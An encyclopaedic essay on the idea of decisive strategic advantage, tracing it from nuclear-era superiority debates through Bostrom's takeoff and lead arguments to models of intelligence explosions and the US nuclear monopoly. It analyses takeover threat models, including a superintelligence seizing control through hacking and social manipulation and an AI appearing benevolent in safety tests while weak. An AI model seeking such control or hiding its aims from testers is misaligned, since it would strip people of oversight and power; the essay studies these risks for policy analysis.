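# Decisive strategic advantage: from Bostrom's scenarios to great-power competition

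## Background: superintelligence, takeoff and the idea of a single world power

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or another source of power that is large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether the first group to build an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, or the AI itself, could dictate to everyone else. Governments and companies have since come to treat something like this advantage as a prize that one country must win before another. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a short history of the idea, pimpale finds that much writing on AI policy assumes it in the background, often without naming it.

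### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts, debug its software and draft its contracts about as well as a competent employee. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One such system would be better than the best physicists at physics and better than the best diplomats at negotiation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it only plays chess. In his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

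An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then design better ones still, is one way of getting from the first level to the second. Suppose that the first such system needs a year to design its successor, and that each successor needs half as long as the one before. The total time in years is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds two however many generations follow. Real systems would eventually run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. If each improvement is also harder to find than the last, the waits may lengthen instead, and there would be no explosion. Much of the disagreement about the idea is over which of these patterns AI research would follow. Bostrom's "crossover point" is the point after which most of a system's further improvement comes from the system itself. A laboratory would be past it if removing all the human researchers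 barely slowed the work.

Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours to weeks, a moderate one months to a few years, and a slow one many years or decades. In a slow takeoff, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, economies might grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year before accelerating further, and people would have time to notice and correct problems. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a faster takeoff would force decisions on a much shorter timescale than human institutions can manage, which would leave little room for trial and error.

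Takeoff speed also affects who ends up ahead. In a fast takeoff, the first project could complete its takeoff before the second begins. In a slower one, several projects might take off at once, with none having a massive lead. Today's large language models need lengthy training, so pimpale expects them to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, which would be a moderate takeoff.

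Superintelligence might lead to a singleton or a multipolar outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government that no state could defy. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest, much as several states hold nuclear weapons now.

The control problem is the problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. For example, a system instructed to raise a hospital's survival rate might turn away the sickest patients. If the builders of a superintelligence have not solved this problem, the machine may hold the decisive strategic advantage rather than its builders.

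### Superiority in the nuclear age

Military planners discussed decisive leads long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet atomic test, American officials worried that the Soviet Union could gain such a lead. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper for President Truman, describes how the Soviet Union could use a surprise attack to cancel out American atomic superiority and create "a military situation decisively in its favor". It warns that when a surprise attack could be decisive, two large arsenals might incite a war rather than deter one. The paper also considers the hydrogen bomb, which neither side yet had. It says the danger of Soviet pressure or attack would rise greatly if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, and that the United States, if it were first, should be able to press the Soviet Union harder "for the time being".

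The officials expected a lead to provide only temporary leverage. They doubted that the existing American arsenal, even if it destroyed every target on the list, would make the Soviet Union ask for peace terms or keep its troops out of Western Europe.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defined nuclear superiority at the request of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, in the *Memorandum from the Secretaries to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, April 24* (1962), published in Foreign Relations of the United States. He wrote that superiority lets a country "disarm the enemy's nuclear forces, conclude the conflict on favorable terms" and prevail as a viable nation, whatever the enemy threatens or does. The memorandum lists 62 American intercontinental missiles against an estimated 10 to 25 Soviet ones, although air force intelligence put the Soviet figure at about 75.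 Lemnitzer concluded that the United States would prevail in a general war, but he granted that the Soviet Union could damage it severely, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that begins with disarming the enemy.

Henry Kissinger, who was both US secretary of state and national security adviser in 1974, doubted that strategic superiority still meant anything. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked in Moscow. "What do you do with it?" Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* opens with the passage.

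In *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982), the strategist Colin Gray rejected warhead counts as the measure of superiority and defined it by what it let the United States do: act freely in peacetime diplomacy, bring crises to an acceptable end and, at the extreme, fight and win a general war. Winning meant that the United States achieved its political objectives and the Soviet Union did not. To win, the country would have to strike Soviet forces and then intercept or absorb the retaliation, using submarine hunting, several layers of missile defence, air defence and civil defence together. The debate continues, and the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects that theories of superiority turn weapons designed to prevent catastrophe into instruments for extracting concessions. It re-examines the crises that advocates cite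 as proof, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

Even what Gray wanted is much less than world domination. The EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the threat of destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A state that can destroy any rival, but cannot stop the rival from destroying it in return, does not meet that standard. The standard also changes over time, so a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

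### From the intelligence explosion to the singleton

The AI side of the idea begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. In passages quoted by organism.earth, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and said that human survival depends on building the machine early. In an early statement of the control problem, he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

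Good's argument about people and machines leaves open who would own the first ultraintelligent machine and how their rivals would respond. The novelist Vernor Vinge brought the argument to a wider public in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good and treats superhuman intelligence as central to the coming change. Vinge thought that without it, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

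Bostrom's contribution was to ask what political order would follow superintelligence. The word "singleton" was in use on a mailing list by November 1998, when Bostrom wrote in a message that he was still looking for a really good definition. He explained that a singleton could be one mind or contain many independent ones. The concept had more to do with global efficiency, such as avoiding a wasteful race to colonise space.

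Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, a note that a philosophy journal printed the following year. The powers of a singleton's single top-level agency would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. World government in the ordinary sense is only one of many types of singleton. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet the definition, but so could a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough people followed and together enforced on the rest.

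All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, and the note's case for a singleton rests on that ability. A singleton could stop dangerous arms races. The case against it is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. In a divided world, a badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make one perpetually stable.

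The note already contains most of the later concept of decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom lists several outcomes that a well-made singleton could avert. In one, a single state, elite group or individual obtains "a decisive technological advantage" through superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources. A party with such a lead could also use it to stop others from catching up, and so become a singleton itself.

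### The contest between states

Bostrom mentioned the single state in passing. Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, focused on competition between states in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). The paper took up a dispute over whether regulation could slow AI down. Sceptics argued that rivalry between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold.

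Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the mechanism. They located the danger in accelerated research rather than in drones and other automated weapons, since a state slightly behind in those can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attacker. Suppose that a government runs an "AI Manhattan Project", gains sole access to advanced AI for some months, and starts an intelligence explosion. If its research then runs fifty times faster (a figure chosen only for illustration), it makes twenty-five years of ordinary progress in six months, and a rival six months behind is now many generations of technology behind. Even if no single generation of weapons is decisive against the one before it, a gap of many generations might let the leader safely disarm rivals that have nuclear weapons.

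To judge whether a government could be months or years ahead in AI, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Those gaps are long, but nuclear knowledge also spread between countries. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped bring on the 1949 test, and Britain had been a formal partner in the project. The nuclear delays are also weak evidence about AI because nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised plants, while AI research, as Shulman and Armstrong described it in 2011, could proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware. The size of a lead in AI would depend largely on whether the leader's own progress outruns the spread of its discoveries, which Shulman and Armstrong identified as a question for study.

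Shulman and Armstrong saw two further differences from the nuclear case. The first was that development itself could be dangerous. Manhattan Project scientists had calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas an AI system might appear benevolent in safety tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful. An accident would threaten everyone, but the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so a state in a race has a reason to trade safety for speed. The second difference was in verifying a treaty. Inspectors would need intrusive access to scientists and computers, and a state that broke the treaty might be strong enough to withstand punishment if its secret project succeeded. One hopeful possibility they saw was that powers that gained a decisive advantage from early AI, without a catastrophe, might use it to enforce safety rules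 and slow down later steps in AI development.

### The position in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so part of the loop that Good imagined already exists, though people are still involved. The leading laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. Shulman and Armstrong had a lead of months in mind, but they tied its military importance to an intelligence explosion, and it matters much less without one.

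### A possibility and a goal

Some writers treat decisive advantage as a possibility to analyse, as Bostrom did in 2014. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also takes this approach, examining whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

Other writers treat a decisive strategic advantage as a goal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage", in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. In this view, every month of lead matters for safety as well as for power. The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that true superintelligence, if possible, would be a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as early nuclear weapons, and that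 whoever gets it first will have a strong incentive to use it.

Such a forecast is not a reason to join the race. The advantage might be attainable but not worth pursuing, if pursuing it made a catastrophe likely enough. Governments might also race for an unattainable advantage because each believed the other was about to win.

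## Bostrom's definition and his argument that a leader could gain the advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" a project "to achieve complete world domination". In his account, whether a project could reach that level depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead.

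### What the definition requires

Bostrom's definition describes an ability, which a project could have and never use. He discussed separately whether a project with that ability would form a singleton.

The word "complete" sets a high standard. The United States had no military equal in the 1990s, but it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A power with a decisive strategic advantage could have stopped them. It would also have to be able to prevail against all its rivals together. If the next three strongest powers could resist the leader by forming an alliance, the leader does not have a decisive strategic advantage, however far ahead it is of each of them.

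The phrase "and other advantages" covers money, allies, secrecy, surprise and good planning. In *Superintelligence 7*, a public discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a small-scale example, since a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards also had hostages, new diseases and many local allies. Better weapons alone would probably not have been enough.

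Bostrom thought that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but he added that "the more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself". A country would therefore gain world power by building superintelligence first only if it had solved the control problem by then.

Bostrom's argument also needs a step from superintelligence to power. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the same reading group, lists the six tasks that Bostrom thought most important for taking control: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI has a "superpower" at one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom supported the step by pointing out that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small difference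 in their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the post quotes, objected that a much larger growth in brains came before humans appeared and brought no such power. A superintelligence might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over what the mouse does. Davis's objection shows that a lead in intelligence does not automatically bring a lead in power, though it does not show that a superintelligence would be weak.

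### Comparing the takeoff with the lead

Suppose the leading project is two months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes while its rival is almost two months from starting. If takeoff lasts twenty years, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time, and the two-month lead makes little difference. Bostrom thought that in a moderate takeoff, the leader might or might not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

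Bostrom estimated how long a lead might be by looking at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons. The leads he found are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
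| Human space launch | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom summarised these six lags as ranging from a few months to a few years, but none falls between four months and three years. If the decisive part of a moderate takeoff lasted three months, five of the six lags would be longer, two of them by only a month. If it lasted six months, only three would be longer.

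The figures also depend on what counts as the same capability. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953. Counting that test would cut the fusion gap from three years to less than one. The followers also had help from spies and published research, and they knew from the leader's success that the technology was possible.

Bostrom suggested that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison, because they need no new factories. In 1976 and 1978, academic researchers discovered two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers had known both ideas since the early 1970s and had kept them secret. So a small group can keep an important idea to itself for years, although the British group gained very little power by doing so.

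Bostrom expected some gap to remain even as surveillance and globalisation helped followers, because some projects have better staff or better luck. If two projects try different approaches and one works, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the winner closely. The expected gap between first and second would shrink only slowly as the number of competitors grew, and Bostrom expected no more than a handful of serious ones.

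### How followers catch up

Followers can copy the leader's discoveries. Bostrom compared the leader to a cyclist riding into a headwind while those behind are sheltered from it. A rival that learns of a laboratory's better training method can use it without paying for the failed experiments that led to it.

Bostrom thought a technological follower could fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's discoveries, as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. The leader might move to a new kind of system, making its later discoveries useless to anyone still running the old kind. Similarly, an engineer in 1960 who was given the design of a modern chip would lack the machines to make it, the software to check it and the training to understand it. A leader that is far enough ahead may also be able to sabotage its rivals or stop leaks. Copying would then keep a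 small lead from growing but do much less once the lead was large.

Bostrom also expected an AI to keep secrets better than a company. Companies leak because employees have their own interests, and a rival can hire or bribe them. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests. But he acknowledged in a note that an AI is software, which a thief could carry out on a portable drive. His argument about loyalty also applies only once AI systems do most of the project's work. Until then, people run the project, and they can leave. A project's lead also depends on how much it publishes.

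### A six-month lead in a one-year takeoff

Bostrom's main example is a moderate takeoff in which two projects overlap, with the leader starting six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Reaching strong superintelligence takes another three months.

The leader reaches the crossover point in month 9 and strong superintelligence in month 12. The rival starts in month 6 and reaches the crossover point in month 15. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence three months before the rival's fastest growth begins. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and time to disable the rival project.

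If the leader is two months ahead, the rival reaches the crossover point in month 11. When the leader finishes in month 12, the rival has been improving itself for a month and needs only two more.

| Lead | Time from crossover to superintelligence | Leader finishes | Rival reaches crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | month 12 | month 15 |
| 2 months | 3 months | month 12 | month 11 |
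| 6 months | 8 months | month 17 | month 15 |
| 2 months | 1 month | month 10 | month 11 |

The leader reaches superintelligence before the rival reaches the crossover if its lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence. The nine months before the crossover make no difference, because both projects have to go through them. A takeoff could last five years and still give the advantage to a project with a six-month lead, provided the stage after the crossover took less than six months.

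This assumes that the second project takes as long as the first to reach the crossover, but it might be quicker. As KatjaGrace pointed out, most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from outside it, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast until then. If the rival could learn from the leader and reach the crossover in five months instead of nine, it would get there in month 11, and a six-month lead would no longer be enough.

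A leader that misses the condition could still be a threat. In every row of the table, it is the only project with superintelligence for exactly as long as its original lead. Whether two months would be enough to disable a rival, or even six months too few, depends on what a superintelligence could do to a project that other people are defending, which the timetable doesn't show.

### Why accelerating growth widens a gap

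A lead in time gives a project a lead in capability only if capability is growing. Suppose both projects follow the same growth curve, with the rival always six months behind. The leader's capability divided by the rival's then equals the factor by which the leader has grown in the last six months.

If growth is exponential, a fixed lead in time keeps the leader ahead by a constant factor. A leader whose capability doubles every six months is always twice as capable as a rival six months behind on the same path, although the absolute difference between them grows.

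If the growth rate itself rises, the ratio rises too. In Bostrom's illustration, human effort alone doubles a system's capability every 18 months. At the crossover point, the system's own work matches that effort. The next doubling takes seven and a half months. Capability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the curve becomes vertical.

A simpler curve with the same end point is I = 1/(18 − t), where I is capability and t is time in months. A rival six months behind has capability 1/(24 − t), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is (24 − t)/(18 − t). The lead stays at six months, but the ratio rises from 1.3 at the start to 2 at month 12, 7 at month 17 and about 61 three days before the end.

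No real system becomes infinitely capable, but the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's can grow even if the growth curve never becomes vertical. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never become infinite at a particular date. By the end of its third month, a leader with a two-month lead would be 1.56 times as capable as its rival, and by the end of its tenth month it would be 3.8 times as capable. Bostrom's argument therefore requires only that growth speed up for long enough.

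### Would growth speed up?

In Bostrom's model of a takeoff, a system's intelligence increases at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). He expected effort to rise steeply once the system could contribute to the work, and he gave several reasons why the difficulty might be low at around the human level. For example, a system able to read could quickly absorb the internet, and a project could buy far more hardware once its system worked.

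Readers in *Superintelligence 6*, the discussion of his chapter on takeoff speed, objected that developers would have used up these easy gains long before. They argued that a system learns to read by reading, so it would already have read most of the internet, and that if hardware were cheap and helpful, the project would already have bought it. The objection has held up well. Developers used much of the public internet and huge amounts of computing power to train large language models that were still well below human level at most work. Bostrom's case now rests on the feedback loop, in which better AI supplies more research effort.

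Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) shows that a system could improve itself forever without ever doubling its intelligence. This would happen if its first redesign added half of its starting intelligence and each later redesign added half as much as the one before. The paper describes such diminishing returns as the usual experience in AI up to that time. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites similar evidence from the wider economy, an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, the world would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace.

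Economists put the two forces into one equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the computers can run. In the version that Ord discusses, the rate of progress is

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. λ is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Growth is exponential if λ equals β and slower if λ is smaller. If λ is larger, the curve eventually becomes vertical.

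Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of the threshold. For the whole American economy between 1930 and 2015, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 with λ set to 1, which makes λ/β about 0.3, so the loop dies down. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses central values for AI research that give a ratio of about 1.4, enough for an explosion. AI software may well be easier to improve than the economy as a whole, but the second estimate's conclusion would reverse if the ratio were a third lower.

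Forethought argues that progress could be very fast even with β at 3.1. If effective research effort grew fivefold every year for a decade, the general level of technology would rise about fiftyfold, as much as in 300 years of ordinary progress. The calculation is sound, but the result depends on the assumed growth in effort. It also doesn't show that a single project would pull ahead, because every country with enough computers might progress just as fast.

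Tasks that only people can do would also slow the loop. If AI systems write code a thousand times faster but a person must still approve each large experiment, the approvals soon limit the speed of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two processes that raise research capacity as technology improves: effective computing power grows, and the share of tasks that need a human shrinks. In the long run, the slower process limits how fast research capacity grows with technology. Growth accelerates only if that process still outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

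Whether a leader pulls ahead also depends on its own choices. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models a project that moves some of its automated researchers from capabilities to other work, such as safety or useful products. Moving a fixed share only delays explosive growth. With the paper's central values, growth becomes exponential instead if the share rises to 47 per cent by the time capability is ten times today's, and to 85 per cent by the time it is a thousand times today's. A leader this cautious would stop pulling away from an equally cautious rival, and a less cautious rival would gain on it.

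### The length of each loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but actual AI systems improve in steps, each of which involves designing, training and testing a new system and then using it to develop the next. Ord calls the time for one step the generation time. He proves that the curve can become vertical only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. If every step takes at least a day, only finitely many steps can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

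In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. Ord doubts that real steps could keep shrinking like this. Improving the instructions and tools around an AI model can take seconds, but these improvements alone soon stop helping. A better training method takes months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades.

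He thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the research loop, then settle into a much faster exponential when the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. The leader's relative advantage would therefore rise, hold steady and then shrink. Suppose that capability doubles once a year with human researchers and ten times a year with automated ones. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival at the first rate and 32 times as capable at the second. If both projects then approach the same limit, the rival catches up, so a leader that wanted lasting control would have to secure it before then.

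Ord's result makes the most extreme takeoffs less likely, but leads could still be dangerous. He points out that rapid self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Even with a constant tenfold speed-up, each year would bring ten years of progress at the ordinary rate, so a rival six months behind would be behind by five years of ordinary progress.

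His analysis also implies that it is hard to know which kind of growth is under way. Whether a curve becomes vertical depends on its whole future course, so a few months of rising growth rates can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Most of these models track efficiency, which amounts to the quantity of AI labour, but even unlimited labour might do badly in areas where it is hard to check whether an answer is good. Diplomacy and military planning seem to be such areas, and both matter a great deal for world domination.

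AI researchers have been divided on the question for years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked how likely AI would be to make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years if it did nearly all research and development. The median answer was in the range of 41 to 60 per cent, as it had been since 2016. The survey was done before AI agents took over much of the coding at the leading laboratories, so it is better evidence of long-standing disagreement than of current opinion.

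### Could one project outrun everyone else?

Fast growth in AI would not by itself put one project ahead of all others. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its small size. It also earns more by selling the technology than by hiding it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

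One reader replied that the project would not need to outproduce the world, since it could concentrate on defeating armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold gain was already a modest requirement. It would turn a billion dollars into ten trillion, roughly an eighth of world output in 2014, while a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also expected that a rich company would be more likely to have its property seized than to seize others'. Larger projects need smaller gains, however. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends $100 billion needs only a 100-fold gain.

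Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, doubted that one project could find the necessary insight. KatjaGrace quotes him as writing that in nine years of AI research he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. He saw intelligence as skill at many separate tasks, so a project would have to beat the rest of the world at improving thousands of components at once. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps the project's competitors too.

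Large language models are evidence against one part of this view and for another. A single training method improved translation, programming, mathematics and legal work together, which would be surprising if each skill needed its own painstaking improvements. But several companies learned the method, and they have stayed close enough to compete for the same customers. That fits the picture of gradual progress that Kokotajlo (2019) described before arguing against it, in which many projects grow together through trade and theft, as in the Industrial Revolution, and coalitions form to balance whoever is ahead.

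Selling an AI to many customers could also divide its power. KatjaGrace noted that the copies of one system might together be more capable than all of humanity but not act as a single force, because they would work for thousands of different owners. The company that made the system would be rich, but it could not direct all the copies towards its own goal unless it had kept some hidden control over them.

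Christiano and Hanson compare a small project with a much larger world of researchers. The strongest reply is that after the crossover, when AI does the research, the number of human experts outside the project matters less than the number and quality of AI researchers inside it. A leader with better models and plenty of computers could then have more research capacity than all its rivals combined. Christiano allowed for something like this, writing that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could find itself with 90 per cent.

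In the same discussion, hosted by KatjaGrace, he agreed with Bostrom that there were reasons to expect a jump in AI capability sudden enough to give one project the advantage, especially if few others saw it coming. Surprise was easier to imagine in 2014, when Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects. Governments now watch the leading laboratories closely, so a project would probably have to rely on speed alone against rivals who already expected it to seek the advantage.

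## Whether the holder would use it, and the test case of the American nuclear monopoly

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several factors that might keep a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage from using it to form a singleton. He argued that most of them would restrain an AI less. His historical comparison was the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

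Good intentions would not restrain the holder from using its advantage. In the discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, one reader complained that the idea of a singleton assumes selfish AIs. Another replied that an AI that cared only about other people would also want ultimate control, because it could then prevent murder, torture or the destruction of society.

### What holds people back

In Bostrom's example, a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much, because extra resources matter less the more one has. If a state valued territory by the square root of its size, ten times the territory would be worth only about 3.2 times as much, so the state would need about a 32 per cent chance of success for the gamble to be worth taking. An AI whose goal is to produce as much of something as possible might value the tenth unit as highly as the first, and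 would then accept any chance above 10 per cent.

A government that commands an AI still has its own values, so this restraint applies to it. But the restraint only rules out gambles with poor odds, and a superintelligence would improve the odds. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the cautious state in the example would gamble too. A cautious government may also act because it expects its rival to catch up and attack, and thinks leaving its advantage unused is the bigger risk.

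People also follow rules that do not maximise anything. A government may be satisfied once it is safe, or may refuse to strike first however much it would gain. American officials reasoned partly in this way. NSC 68, in a passage Blitz quotes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejected preventive war, which means starting a war now for fear of a worse one later. It warned that the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". An AI would have such scruples only if its builders had managed to instil them, and a government keeps them as long as the officials who hold them stay in charge.

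Uncertainty is another restraint. Revolutionaries who win often fail to create the society they promised, which makes people wary of drastic steps that are untried and irreversible. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might predict the consequences better. A government could ask its AI for a forecast, but if it could not tell whether the AI shared its aims, it would not know whether to trust the answer.

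Conspirators also have to fear each other. Suppose a hundred people jointly hold the advantage, and sixty of them seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen, since a majority of those left is enough at each step. None of the original hundred can be sure of ending up in the last group, so they all have a reason to uphold the existing rules.

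This problem would not arise for an AI that was a single unified agent. Bostrom conceded in a note that it might still arise for a group of people who controlled the AI, unless they found new ways to bind themselves to an agreement. How much the problem would restrain a government depends on how many people must cooperate in a takeover. A president who wants to conquer the world with an ordinary army needs thousands of officers to obey, and some of them may refuse or turn on the president. If AI systems could do the officers' work, the president might need only a few aides.

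The last restraint is the harm a war would do. An AI might not care how many people died, although it would presumably care about losing the power stations and computers it ran on. A government would care about its citizens' lives, its economy and its allies. Bostrom thought the harm from conquering the world by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large" even when only one side had the bomb.

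### Could the United States have dominated the world?

Bostrom wrote that the United States might have held a decisive military advantage, or been able to gain one, during its nuclear monopoly and for some time afterwards. The first claim is about the arsenal the country had, and the second is about the arsenal it could have built.

The existing arsenal was small. The table gives the official count and total explosive power from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, next to a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

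| Year | Official count | Explosive power in megatons | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two counts differ by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but they probably do not conflict. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of that year's official count and the next year's, rounded up where necessary. This would make sense if the official figures are for the middle of each year and Gartner's are estimates for the end.

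Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In the spring of 1947, the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, mass production of bombs did not begin until March 1949, five months before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

In September 1945, the US Army Air Forces estimated that they wanted at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. On the official count, the stockpile passed the minimum between 1948 and 1949 and the ideal between 1951 and 1952. The United States therefore had fewer bombs than the air force's minimum for nearly all of its monopoly.

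The United States would also have struggled to deliver its atomic bombs. The B-29 bombers that attacked Hiroshima flew about 1,500 miles each way from Tinian, whereas Moscow is more than 4,000 miles from Maine. Until longer-range bombers and aerial refuelling arrived towards the end of the period, an attack would have depended on bases in Britain and other countries. This dependence would have made world domination difficult, because the host governments might have objected.

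Military planners still prepared for such an attack. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) describes two secret Pentagon plans, BROILER and TROJAN, as plans for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. These plans don't show that a president would have ordered an attack, and officers also doubted that one would succeed. In May 1949, a committee led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, and concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

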